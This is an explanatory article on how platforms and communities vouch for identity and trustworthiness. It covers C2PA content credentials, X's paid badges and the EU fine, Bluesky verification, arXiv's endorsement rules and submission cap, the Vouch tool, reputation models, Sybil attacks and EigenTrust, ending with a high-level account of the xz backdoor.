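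Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, has a more urgent reason to sign. Its representative Kyrylo Lesin told a 2025 conference session that it had faced aggressive disinformation campaigns since Russia's invasion, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology*. At the same session, Khalifa Said Rashid of Chanzo, a Tanzanian news site, described people impersonating its brand. Suspilne has since passed the C2PA conformance program. CEETV, a trade news site, reports that SSL.com gave Suspilne both certificates for free, one for the C2PA record and one for the broadcaster's identity.

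In October 2026 Suspilne explained its approach at a meeting in Tokyo, where a Japanese broadcaster revealed that it had been using C2PA in production for a year. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, the Japanese journalist 小寺 (2026) concluded from the meeting that people once hoped C2PA would expose fakes, but its main task now is to sign what is genuine. He adds that specialised news editing programs do not support C2PA, although Adobe's Premiere does and Sony released the first camcorder that supports it in 2025.

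In a report on an April IPTC meeting in Toronto, Kaptur describes the same problem elsewhere. Older newsroom tools strip the records when they import a file, and converting a video to another format breaks the hash. CBC/Radio-Canada and others therefore recommend that publishers add their own signature at publication, after these steps.

The British government's trial began in October. Government Communications planned to run it for a few weeks so that the public, journalists and fact-checkers could confirm that material came from an official channel. It suggested using Adobe's free Inspect tool, which accepted Horshack's forged Nikon image without mentioning the revocation. In its announcement, Government Communications did not say which register, if any, confirms the government's name. The IPTC's list is for news publishers, so a ministry would need another one.

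### What survives on platforms

Most people see news pictures on platforms that the publisher does not control. LinkedIn marks images that carry valid Content Credentials with a small icon, and users who click on it can see the tool that made the signature and the owner of the certificate. But LinkedIn removes the C2PA data from the image it displays, so users can't run it through a validator and have to trust LinkedIn's account of what the publisher signed. TikTok reads the C2PA data in videos at upload and uses it to label AI-generated content.

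Elsewhere, readers usually don't see the signature unless they install a browser extension or run the original file through a checking tool. Publishers' own websites sometimes drop the signature when they make smaller copies of a picture. Publishers can fix this by changing the settings and signing every copy, but they can't control what other companies' sites do.

The IPTC recommends invisible watermarks and fingerprints for those cases, since they can survive a crop or a screenshot. Companies usually keep their watermarking methods secret because knowing the method makes the mark easier to remove. As a result, there are many incompatible systems, and the current specification requires a validator to query each registered one in turn. Adobe has published the details of its TrustMark watermark, which protects against accidental loss but not deliberate removal.

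Both methods also produce errors. A false match could attach the Courier's name to a picture it never published, so the IPTC suggests storing a small copy of the original for comparison. This protects much better against careless platforms than against forgers.

The IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. But as long as platforms strip the records, a missing one is no evidence against the publisher. Treating it as a warning would also penalise outlets that cannot afford to sign. The IPTC reported that Angela Pacienza, executive editor of the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail, told publishers at the Toronto meeting not to expect help from big technology companies. Publishers can sign their work without that help, but most readers will see the signature only if platforms keep and display it.

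## Verification badges on X and Bluesky

Social networks can show users who is posting without signed files. Because they run the accounts, they can check who owns one and put a badge beside the name. The network is vouching for the account, so the badge covers everything posted from it, but the badge is lost when someone copies a picture elsewhere. X (formerly Twitter) and Bluesky, a much smaller rival, both use a white tick on a blue background, but they award it in very different ways.

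### Twitter's original badge

Twitter introduced its free badge in 2009 because impostors were posing as celebrities. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), a ruling against X, staff confirmed who was behind an account before granting the badge, and could contact the person to check. In its later years the programme accepted only accounts that were "active, notable, and authentic", so a user called Anonymous Joe could not have qualified.

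The notability rule made the badge look like an honour. In November 2017 Twitter gave one to Jason Kessler, who had organised the white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, that August. As identity vouching, the badge was correct, because the account was Kessler's. After an outcry, Twitter acknowledged that people took the badge for an endorsement, stopped accepting applications from the public and removed the badges of Kessler and several other far-right figures. Removing badges for bad conduct probably made the confusion worse, because people would assume that Twitter approved of those who kept them.

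### Badges for sale

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 28 October 2022 and dismissed the old verification rules as a "lords & peasants system". From 9 November, anyone could get the badge by subscribing for $7.99 a month, without proving their identity. Twitter employees had written a long document warning of impersonation, and one of them later told the Commission that the people in charge had received it before the launch. Impostors soon bought badges for accounts posing as Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the games company Valve. Twitter suspended sales after two days.

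The best-known impostor account used the name and logo of the drug maker Eli Lilly. On 10 November the account announced that insulin was now free, and the real company had to apologise from its own account. Lilly's shares fell by more than 4% the next day, and many people blamed the fake tweet.

The timing makes it doubtful that the tweet caused the fall in Lilly's shares. It appeared on Thursday while the stock market was open, but the shares fell on Friday, after Lilly had denied the announcement. Other large drug makers' shares also fell on Friday, although the market as a whole rose. The joke drew attention to the price of insulin, and some investors may have feared political pressure, but nobody has shown that this moved the shares. The harm to Twitter is easier to establish, because Lilly stopped advertising there.

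Twitter resumed subscription sales on 12 December. Subscribers now needed a confirmed phone number, an account at least 90 days old and no recent profile changes. Twitter also introduced gold badges for companies and grey ones for governments. In April 2023 it removed the old badges from people who had not subscribed, though Musk paid for a few celebrities' subscriptions. The novelist Stephen King told his followers that he had not subscribed, although his account stated that he had.

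A month later, on 22 May, a picture of black smoke beside the Pentagon, probably AI-generated, spread on Twitter with claims of an explosion. One of the accounts that posted it had a blue badge and the name Bloomberg Feed, but no connection to the news agency. The S&P 500 dipped by a fraction of one percent and recovered within minutes, as the local fire department denied that anything had happened. The link between the posts and the market is much stronger than in Lilly's case, because the dip coincided with the posts.

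The Russian state broadcaster RT also posted the picture, then deleted it. A stricter identity check would not have prevented that post, because the account was RT's own. Such a check might have stopped Bloomberg Feed from getting a badge, since the account's name falsely suggested a link to a news agency.

### One mark, two meanings

According to X's help page, the badge now means that an account has an active subscription and meets certain conditions, not that X has checked an identity document. The account must have a name, a photo, recent activity and a confirmed phone number, and show no signs of deception. These conditions allow pseudonyms and fictional characters. X offers a separate identity check, but the badge does not require it.

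The badge itself hardly changed. Until the Commission ruled, clicking it opened a box that read "This account is verified", and an account whose owner had passed the identity check showed almost the same message, with "ID" added. In a 2023 survey by Xiao and colleagues, which the Commission cites, more than half the respondents wrongly believed that the badge still required proof of identity.

A badge is useful to the extent that genuine accounts are more likely to have one than impostors. Suppose ten accounts use the same actor's name and only one is genuine. If the genuine account has a 90% chance of having a badge and each impostor has a 1% chance, then across many such groups about 91% of the badges belong to genuine accounts.

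Now suppose anyone can buy a badge. Many actors don't bother to buy one, so the genuine account's chance of having a badge drops to 30%, while each impostor's rises to 20%. Only about 14% of the badges then belong to genuine accounts, hardly better than the 10% from picking accounts at random. If X's reviewers turned away three-quarters of the impostors who tried to buy badges, the share would rise to 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a badge can lose most of its value even if the platform catches most impostors.

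X reviews applications using software that compares names and photos with those of existing badge-holders, and staff who look for signs of impersonation. The European Commission estimated from X's figures for applications and staff that reviewers could spend an average of at most 53 to 79 seconds on each account. That may be enough time to spot a copy of a famous account, but not to find out who an unknown person is.

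The subscription also makes subscribers' replies more prominent. Under the old system, badge-holders tended to get attention because they were well known. Now subscribers can buy some of that attention, and other users are not told that the prominence was paid for. France's campaign finance regulator announced in July 2023 that candidates could not use the boost in the six months before an election, because it amounted to advertising.

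### The European Commission's decision

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*, €45 million of this was for X's verification badge. The rest was for failing to give researchers access to data and failing to keep a usable public register of advertisements.

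The Act does not require platforms to verify anyone, but it forbids designs that deceive users. The Commission argued that X had kept the appearance of a strict check after abolishing the check. Selling badges was not in itself the offence. The Commission pointed out that Meta also sells badges on Facebook and Instagram but asks buyers for a government identity document, although it did not rule on whether Meta's scheme was lawful.

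In an August 2023 risk assessment, X acknowledged that some users might wrongly think it had verified subscribers' identities, and that this could give those accounts undue influence over people's political beliefs. X also told the Commission that it had not researched how users understood the badge. Its explanation of the badge's new meaning was three clicks away from the timeline, where people see the badge.

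X replied that users generally knew about the change, that Twitter's old system had faults too, and that any system makes mistakes. The second point is fair, as the Kessler episode shows. The first also has some merit, because the survey dates from 2023 and users had more than two years to learn the new meaning before the ruling. But the European consumer organisation BEUC observed in *Renting credibility* (2026) that people on X still regularly call badge-holders "verified users".

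Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the ruling in January 2026, months before the Commission did, and called it a "censorship order". Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026) reports that they singled out the ruling's example of a Donald Duck parody account with a badge. The account is a weak example of deception, and the Commission conceded that users might see through such accounts. It was more worried about foreign governments posing as ordinary citizens during elections. The charge of censorship doesn't fit this part of the ruling, which concerns what X tells users about an account, not what the account may post.

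### A new word and an appeal

BetaNews' *Elon Musk tries to avoid EU wrath* (2025) reported that X had already begun to show European users a disclaimer about the badge in June 2025. After the ruling, X stopped calling badge-holders "verified" in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and now calls them "Premium" users. X's help page includes the line "Spoiler: It's business as usual" in its explanation of the change.

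The new word removes a false statement, but the tick remains, and most people see the tick in their timeline without opening the box that contains the word. It is unclear whether the change satisfies the European Commission. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its breaches, but its announcement, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), covers advertising and researchers' access to data and does not mention the badge.

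X and Musk appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. X accuses the Commission of bias and of violating its right to defend itself, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* (2026). In September the US Justice Department asked to join the case on X's side. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, quote a department official who accused the Commission of pursuing American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission's decision names Musk and X's American parent companies, but also the subsidiary that provides the service in Europe. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the decision in court.

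### Domain names as handles

Bluesky's first method of verification needs no badge. Every account has a permanent identifier, which users rarely see, and a handle, which is always a domain name. New users normally get a handle under Bluesky's own domain, such as courier.bsky.social. To use harbourcourier.com instead, the Courier publishes its account's identifier in the domain's DNS entry or in a file on its website. Bluesky's software looks up the domain, finds the identifier and confirms that the account lists that domain as its handle.

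A domain handle on Bluesky proves control of the domain, much like a certificate authority's test for a web certificate. It costs nothing beyond the price of the domain and requires no approval. The Courier can also vouch for a reporter, Nina Hart, by giving her the handle nina.harbourcourier.com. When she leaves, the paper deletes the entry for her handle and it stops working, but she keeps her posts and followers because they are tied to her account's permanent identifier.

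By April 2025 more than 270,000 accounts had linked a domain in this way (Bluesky, 2025), less than 1% of the roughly 35 million accounts at the time. The method works well for readers who know the Courier's real address, but does little for those who would accept harbour-courier.com just as readily. beSpacific's *Thoughts on Bluesky Verification* (2025) quotes the programmer Steve Klabnik, who likes domain handles but doubts that most people think about domains as programmers do.

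In late 2024, Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech found that 44% of the 100 most-followed accounts on Bluesky had at least one lookalike account, often with the same photo and description. The owner of a genuine account could prove their identity with a domain, but a hurried user would notice the photo first, and impostors took advantage of this.

### Trusted verifiers

On 21 April 2025 Bluesky added its own verification badge. The company gives it to accounts it considers authentic and notable, and lets selected organisations, called trusted verifiers, give badges to others. A verifier's own badge has a scalloped edge. The New York Times, for example, can verify its journalists, and anyone who taps a journalist's badge can see which organisation vouched for them.

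Bluesky appoints the verifiers, and its moderators review each badge they issue. Its role is much like that of a browser maker with a trust list, but it has closer control, since browser makers do not inspect each certificate. At launch the company chose the verifiers without accepting applications, but it later opened a form for people who want a badge and organisations that want to become verifiers.

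A Bluesky verification is a record in the verifier's signed repository that contains the verified account's identifier and its handle and display name at the time. Any account can write such a record, but Bluesky's app ignores it unless the author is on the company's list. Another app built on the same protocol could use a different list. If the verified account's owner changes the handle or display name, the record no longer matches and the badge disappears, so Hart could not get a badge as a reporter and then rename herself after the finance minister. X similarly removes the badge when someone changes their name or photo and restores it after a review.

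A verifier withdraws a badge by deleting the verification record. Bluesky can also remove a verifier from its list, and every badge that depended on that verifier alone would then disappear, much as websites can lose browsers' trust through no fault of their own when browsers stop trusting their certificate authority. Bluesky could reduce the disruption by issuing replacement badges.

It is less clear what a newspaper's badge means after a journalist changes jobs. If Hart leaves the Courier, its badge still identifies her correctly, but users who tap it and see the Courier's name will probably assume that she works there. If the Courier deletes the record, she loses proof of her identity even though her identity hasn't changed. If it keeps the record, readers may credit the paper with her new work. A work handle under the Courier's domain shows employment better, and a badge from Bluesky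 itself would be better proof of identity.

Mistakes can also hurt genuine users. When US Vice President JD Vance joined Bluesky in June 2025, its automatic impersonation defences briefly suspended his account. Bluesky restored it and gave it a badge. An ordinary person with a famous name might wait longer to have their account restored, and would struggle to get a badge because of the notability rule.

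Some users disliked the idea of verification badges when Bluesky introduced them, as Gizmodo's *Bluesky launches user verification after initial skepticism of checkmarks* (2025) reported. Bluesky has repeated Twitter's decision to combine identity with notability, so its badge may also come to look like an honour. Showing who vouched for an account reduces this risk, at least for people who tap the badge. Users can also hide all badges in the settings.

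### What a badge-holder can lose

X has its own version of vouching by employers, in which an organisation can add a mark to its employees' accounts. When it launched in 2023, this cost $1,000 a month plus $50 for each additional account. Someone who buys only an individual subscription gets no such backing:

| | X's blue badge | Bluesky domain handle | Bluesky badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone checks | Subscription, phone number and signs of impersonation | Control of the domain | The person's or organisation's identity, and for Bluesky's own badges also notability |
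| Who pays | Usually the holder, every month | The domain's owner, for the domain | Nobody pays for the badge |
| Who can revoke it | X, at any time and without notice | The domain's owner | The verifier or Bluesky |
| What a liar risks | The subscription and the account | The domain's reputation | The reputation of a known person or organisation |

Badges on X and Bluesky apply to accounts and do not indicate whether a post is true. X can remove a badge from an account that breaks its rules, but it states that it does not endorse what badge-holders say. A journalist with a Bluesky badge who publishes a false story may keep the badge, since she is still the person it names. She risks her reputation and perhaps her job, because readers and her editor know who she is.

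A stranger with a paid badge on X has much less at stake. BEUC notes that subscriptions start at $3 a month, but that tier only boosts replies, and the badge requires a more expensive one. Even at $8, a swindler who takes $400 from one victim can pay the first month's fee for 50 accounts. A former Twitter employee told the Commission that a fee of this size can deter some kinds of spam but is trivial for a government running a manipulation campaign. Subscribers can also apply for a share of X's revenue, so an anonymous account that attracts a large audience with invented news may earn more than its badge costs.

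## Personal endorsement at arXiv and in open-source software

At arXiv, the main website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, individual researchers vouch for newcomers, whereas on X and Bluesky a company or an organisation decides who gets a badge. Some open-source software projects also use personal endorsement. In 2026 both arXiv and these projects began to rely on it more, because AI can now produce papers and code that look competent.

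arXiv grew out of personal acquaintance. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalls that physics institutes in the 1980s mailed their new papers only to friends, because postage cost money. In 1991 the physicist Paul Ginsparg wrote software to automate the exchange. The early users were professional researchers, and an author who posted bad work lost standing among them. Moderators still trust authors whose earlier papers caused no problems, and they look more closely at new ones.

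### From an email address to an endorser

arXiv has required endorsement since 2004, but for years most newcomers hardly noticed. An email address at a known university or research institute normally qualified them automatically. The address was weak evidence, since it showed only that the institution had given somebody an account. A first-year student of another subject could have the same kind of address as a professor, and nobody at the university checked what either of them sent to arXiv.

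On 21 January 2026 arXiv stopped automatically endorsing submitters on the basis of an institutional email address alone. According to its help page for mathematicians, *Math Endorsement*, automatic endorsement now also requires the submitter to have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author has already submitted. A doctoral student whose supervisor posted their joint paper last year can therefore still qualify automatically. Anyone who doesn't meet both conditions, such as a student without an earlier paper, needs an endorsement from an established author in the field. People who have already posted in the same section of arXiv do not need a new endorsement.

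Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, attributed the change to a rise in fraudulent submissions, many of them written by AI. Library Learning Space (2026) quotes him as saying the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

arXiv asks endorsers either to know the person or to see the paper, and to refuse anyone unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field. Endorsers don't have to read the paper in detail or check that it is correct. They vouch that the newcomer belongs to a research community, which is more than vouching for identity but well short of judging the work reliable. Moderators can still reject the paper.

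arXiv also restricts who can endorse. An endorser needs a certain number of papers in the field, and only papers submitted between three months and five years ago count. But arXiv keeps the endorser's name private. A reader who finds a bad paper cannot see who let its author in, so an endorser who is careless risks losing the right to endorse but not a public reputation. On Bluesky, by contrast, anyone who taps a badge can see which organisation granted it.

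### Bans and a cap

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its new limit on submissions, adds that the last of these months produced almost 9,000 support tickets. The first doubling took eight years, which is growth of about 10% a year. The second took two, or about 40% a year.

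The growth is uneven. Gault (2026) writes that computer science submissions have grown sixfold in two years, but Avasthi (2026), a scientist who opposes the new limit, gives the sixfold figure for the artificial intelligence category alone. Avasthi must be right, because computer science already made up more than a third of arXiv's submissions in 2024, and six times a third of 20,569 is more than arXiv received in total in September 2026.

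In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. In the announcement, quoted by 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer science section, argued that authors are responsible for whatever their tools produce. arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" for a ban, such as references to nonexistent papers or a leftover chatbot note to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts liked the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

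arXiv announced that a banned author's later papers would have to pass peer review before it accepted them. But Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026) in July that arXiv imposes this condition in some cases, depending on the reason for the ban, and usually lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers. arXiv holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. When a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and punish the member responsible. Strangers sometimes add a collaboration's name to a paper without telling it, which is a small-scale form of impersonating an institution.

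On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month and three active ones at a time. Dietterich, by then chair of its editorial advisory council, said that a small proportion of authors were sending in many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks. Rejected papers count towards the limit, because moderators have to deal with them too.

The limit applies only to the person who submits the paper. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting, and Avasthi correctly points out that a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, can do the same. The January rule makes this harder, however. A paper mill that wants to post 100 papers a month now needs 50 submitters. Under the old rule, 50 university addresses would have been enough, but now each newcomer also needs an earlier paper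 or a willing endorser. The cap makes endorsed accounts more valuable, so more people may try to buy endorsements.

The cap did not immediately reduce total submissions. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. If arXiv enforced the cap without exceptions, the October papers came from at least 21,076 different submitters, so a few very prolific people could not have produced the record by themselves.

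These totals don't show that endorsement has failed, because they include everyone who submits, while the rule affects only people submitting for the first time or for the first time in a new field. An established author who uses AI to write more papers in the same field doesn't need an endorsement. The totals also leave out people who gave up because nobody would endorse them, including some with worthless papers and some with good ones.

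A better test would compare the number of first-time submitters, and the number of their papers that moderators rejected, before and after 21 January. arXiv has not published those figures with its totals. A graph that Ginsparg shared with the research institute Data & Society shows the rejection rate climbing after ChatGPT became widely used in 2023, but it stops in September 2025, four months before the change. The totals do show how much work the volunteers face, which is a good reason to try something.

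### Researchers without an institution

Endorsement is hardest to get for people who work alone. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor, but an engineer who does mathematics in the evenings may not know anyone with recent arXiv papers. arXiv advises such people to look up the authors they cite and write to them, but warns against emailing many at once.

In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher published an exchange with arXiv's support staff from 11 to 16 January, just before the rule changed. The researcher had disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. Staff replied that they could not make exceptions and kept no list of potential endorsers beyond what the site provides. The researcher says arXiv never responded to their proposal that it hold papers like theirs provisionally while its own staff reviewed them. They argue that a rule that looks neutral shuts out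 a protected group and may breach US disability law. This is one person's account of one case, and no court has considered the argument. But the practical complaint is sound, since finding an endorser takes social contacts that have little to do with a paper's quality.

Some people affected by the rule accept the reasons for it. A programmer who posts on the forum Hacker News as mindcrime supported the January change and thought it was probably worth the drawbacks, but called it distressing how much harder a first submission would become for people outside academia.

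Some newcomers now ask strangers for endorsement on public forums. If a stranger agrees after reading only a short description, the endorsement means very little. At least one established researcher has published conditions for such requests, including that the newcomer submit a full draft for AI review. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the endorsement depend on checking the paper again.

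Avasthi would go further in that direction. Real research produces raw data, code and earlier versions, which honest authors could easily attach and which would be hard to fake for a large number of papers. arXiv could let papers with these records through quickly, whoever wrote them, and use software to test whether the statistics can be recomputed from the data. This would help the engineer without contacts. It would do less for a paper that consists of an argument, and AI agents that can run analyses can also produce plausible records. arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it improves its own tools.

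### Vouch

Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes, usually as a "pull request" on the code-hosting site GitHub. Maintainers, often volunteers, decide what to accept. Writing a plausible change used to require some understanding of the project, which kept most unqualified people away. A coding assistant can now write one in minutes for someone who has never read the code, but the maintainer still has to read the whole change.

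Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded HashiCorp and now develops the terminal Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026. He credited the idea to Pi, a coding agent whose developer already used a similar system. A project that adopts Vouch keeps a text file in its repository with one username per line. Maintainers can vouch for someone, which adds their username to the file, or denounce them, which adds it with a minus sign in front and an optional reason. When someone opens a pull request, a script checks the file and can automatically close the request if they are not listed or have been denounced.

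Each project decides how people get on the list. In Ghostty, a newcomer first opens a discussion that briefly explains the change they want to make, in their own words and not an AI's. A maintainer who approves adds the newcomer to the list with a one-word comment. The explanation is meant to show that a person understands the proposal before anyone spends time on the code. The rule doesn't ban AI, which Hashimoto uses himself.

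Projects can also use each other's lists. Suppose the Harbour Courier publishes the software behind its website and accepts everyone Ghostty has vouched for. Those programmers could then contribute to the Courier's code without an introduction, and the Courier could also block anyone Ghostty had denounced. Hashimoto hoped that projects with similar values would build a web of trust this way.

Other projects have adopted parts of the tool. OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent, uses the file mainly to block people. It closes issues and pull requests from denounced users, but anyone not on the list can take part as usual. This is much easier on newcomers but gives less protection, because a denounced person can come back with a new account. GitHub responded to the same pressure in February 2026 by letting projects restrict pull requests to existing collaborators or switch them off.

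Critics objected that many contributors begin by fixing one small bug, and that some would leave rather than introduce themselves first. Ghostty's requirement is light, so it probably drives away few contributors, but a project with busy maintainers could leave requests unanswered for weeks. A vouched contributor can also start sending careless work later, or sell the account.

Shared denunciations are the more serious problem. A maintainer may denounce somebody for spam or after a quarrel, and a project that imports the list won't know which unless it looks into the case. The denounced person may not know which projects have imported the entry, and Vouch has no common procedure for appeals. A mistaken denunciation can therefore follow someone across many projects, which is worse than a mistaken vouch that lets in one bad contributor, whom maintainers can remove. Projects would be safer importing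 other people's vouches and treating their denunciations as a reason to look more closely.

### When honesty pays

Economists have a simple model of why a trusted person stays honest. Suppose being trusted is worth v in each period. Something worth 1 in the next period is worth d today, where d is between 0 and 1. It reflects both how patient people are and how likely they are to still be around. Someone who stays honest can look forward to

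dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv / (1 − d)

on top of today's v. Someone who cheats today gains an extra g but, if everybody finds out and never trusts them again, loses that whole future. Honesty therefore pays as long as g is less than dv/(1 − d).

With v = 1 and d = 0.9, the limit is 9, so cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than nine periods' worth of trust. The limit is 1 when d = 0.5 and 99 when d = 0.99. A professor who expects to publish for another 20 years has a high d, while someone who needs one more paper on a CV for next month's job application has a low d and may decide an invented paper is worth the risk.

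The limit also assumes that cheating is always caught. If it is caught only half the time, the expected loss is halved, and the limit falls from 9 to 4.5. arXiv's high standard of proof protects innocent authors, but it also means many guilty ones will go unpunished.

The model also assumes that a cheat cannot return under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines online communities where people can. If people can change names freely and newcomers get the same treatment as everyone else, a cheat loses nothing by starting again. Friedman and Resnick concluded that such communities have to distrust newcomers, who must "pay their dues" through a period of worse treatment before others cooperate with them fully.

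The length of this probation determines how much cheating it can deter. Suppose newcomers get nothing for n periods and v in each period after that. A cheat who returns under a new name then loses n periods of trust, worth dv(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) today. For v = 1 and d = 0.9:

| Probation | What a cheat loses by starting again |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 period | 0.9 |
| 5 periods | 3.7 |
| 10 periods | 5.9 |
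| 20 periods | 7.9 |
| Never trusted again | 9 |

If a cheat gains 3 from an invented paper, a probation of five periods, which loses the cheat 3.7, is enough to deter it. But honest newcomers serve the same probation and lose the same amount, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. Independent researchers complain about this loss, which would exist even if arXiv ran its system perfectly.

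Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to reduce the burden on newcomers. An entry fee works like probation but excludes people who can't afford it. Alternatively, a trusted intermediary could give each person exactly one pseudonym for a given community, using cryptography so that even the intermediary could not link the pseudonym to the person. Cheats could not return under a new name, so newcomers would not need to prove themselves. But the intermediary would have to make sure that nobody gets two pseudonyms.

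arXiv's one-year bans also depend on this. A banned author who could come back with a new university address would hardly suffer from a ban. The January rule means that such a person also needs another paper to claim or another endorser, which makes the ban a more credible threat.

### Fake crowds

Counting names is a poor way to measure support if one person can have several. In a Sybil attack, somebody creates many false identities to gain influence in a system that counts or weighs them. The term, introduced in Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

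Douceur asked whether the members of a network could prevent Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many members, without a central authority. One method is to make each identity do work that uses up resources, such as solving a computational puzzle. Someone with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still present at least 50 identities. The test also has to reach every identity at the same time, because otherwise an attacker can use the same computer to pass it for one identity after another. He concluded that without a trusted authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

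Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not solve the problem either. If a network admits anyone with vouches from three members, three dishonest members can admit as many fake ones as they like. arXiv requires only one endorsement, so a single dishonest endorser would be enough. But arXiv has defences that Douceur's network lacks. Its administrators can see who endorsed whom and revoke endorsements, and new members can't endorse others until they have papers at least three months old. These defences rely on arXiv acting as the central authority.

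### EigenTrust and its chosen members

A reputation system can try to improve on simple counting by giving more weight to the opinions of people who are themselves trusted. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003), from Stanford, presents such a system for file-sharing networks in which some members offered fakes.

Each member i keeps a score for every other member j, the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones. Negative scores count as zero, and the software divides each score by i's total, so that i has exactly one unit of trust to distribute. Call the share that i gives to j c(i, j). The overall trust in j is then

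t(j) = (1 − a) × [c(1, j) t(1) + c(2, j) t(2) + …] + a × p(j)

The part in square brackets adds up everyone's opinion of j, weighted by how much the network trusts each of them. The last term covers the pre-trusted members, a small group the designers choose at the start, such as the network's founders. If there are five of them, p(j) is one-fifth for each and zero for everyone else. The number a, for example 0.1, sets how much this choice counts. Since each member's trust depends on everyone else's, the software starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the values settle.

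Suppose a network has three honest members, A, B and C, and only A is pre-trusted. A divides its trust equally between B and C, B divides its trust equally between A and C, and C gives all of its trust to A. Two fake accounts, M and N, trust only each other. Without the last term, M and N could keep any trust they started with by passing it back and forth forever. With a = 0.1, they lose a tenth of their remaining trust in each round and end up with none.

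Now suppose M tricks C into giving it a tenth of C's trust. If M acts alone and rates nobody, EigenTrust passes M's trust on to the pre-trusted member. If M also creates N, and the two rate only each other, the result is very different:

| Member | No one is tricked | C is tricked, M alone | C is tricked, M and N together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (pre-trusted) | 47.6% | 46.3% | 37.2% |
| B | 21.4% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
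| C | 31.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| M | 0% | 2.7% | 11.5% |
| N | not applicable | not applicable | 10.3% |

By creating one extra account, M raises its trust from 2.7% to 11.5%. The two fake accounts together hold almost 22% of the network's trust because one honest member made a small mistake. Creating thousands more accounts would not increase their total, which depends only on how much trust flows out of the honest group. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced fake downloads even when malicious members cooperated, but it depends on its pre-trusted members to keep the honest group's mistakes small.

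Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that a system that doesn't choose any trusted members in advance cannot be safe against Sybil attacks. They considered symmetric rules, which use only the pattern of ratings and not the identities of the members. An attacker can copy the entire network with fake accounts that rate each other exactly as the real members do. The fake copy of the most trusted member has the same pattern of ratings around it as the original, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score, and the attacker then controls an account tied for the highest rank.

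Resisting fake accounts requires measuring trust from a particular starting point. If ratings are treated as pipes, A's trust in M is the amount that can flow from A to M. All of it must pass through the pipe from C to M, which carries a tenth of C's trust, and fake accounts on M's side cannot widen that pipe. Cheng and Friedman showed that some rules of this kind resist Sybil attacks. EigenTrust also has a starting point, but M still gained from a fake account, so a starting point alone is not enough.

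Somebody therefore has to decide whom to trust first. Browser makers decide this for web certificates through their trust lists, and Bluesky decides it by appointing verifiers. Vouch spreads this power more widely by leaving the choice to each project, starting with its own maintainers, but people who work on several projects may have to earn trust several times.

### The xz backdoor

All these systems treat a long, good record as a reason for trust. In 2024 an attacker who had spent more than two years building such a record nearly gained secret access to many of the world's servers.

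For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack on the project in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Someone using the name Jia Tan first sent a small, harmless patch in October 2021 and continued with useful work. In the spring of 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began complaining on the mailing list that the project was moving too slowly and needed another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in the future.

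Nobody has found any trace of Kumar or Ens elsewhere, and many people suspect that whoever was behind Jia Tan also invented them. If so, this was a Sybil attack on one tired man, and two or three accounts were enough to look like public opinion on a quiet mailing list.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 began releasing new versions. On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor. Part of it was hidden in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public code repository, where others might have read it. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads the xz library indirectly. On those systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with the attacker's private key run commands without logging in.

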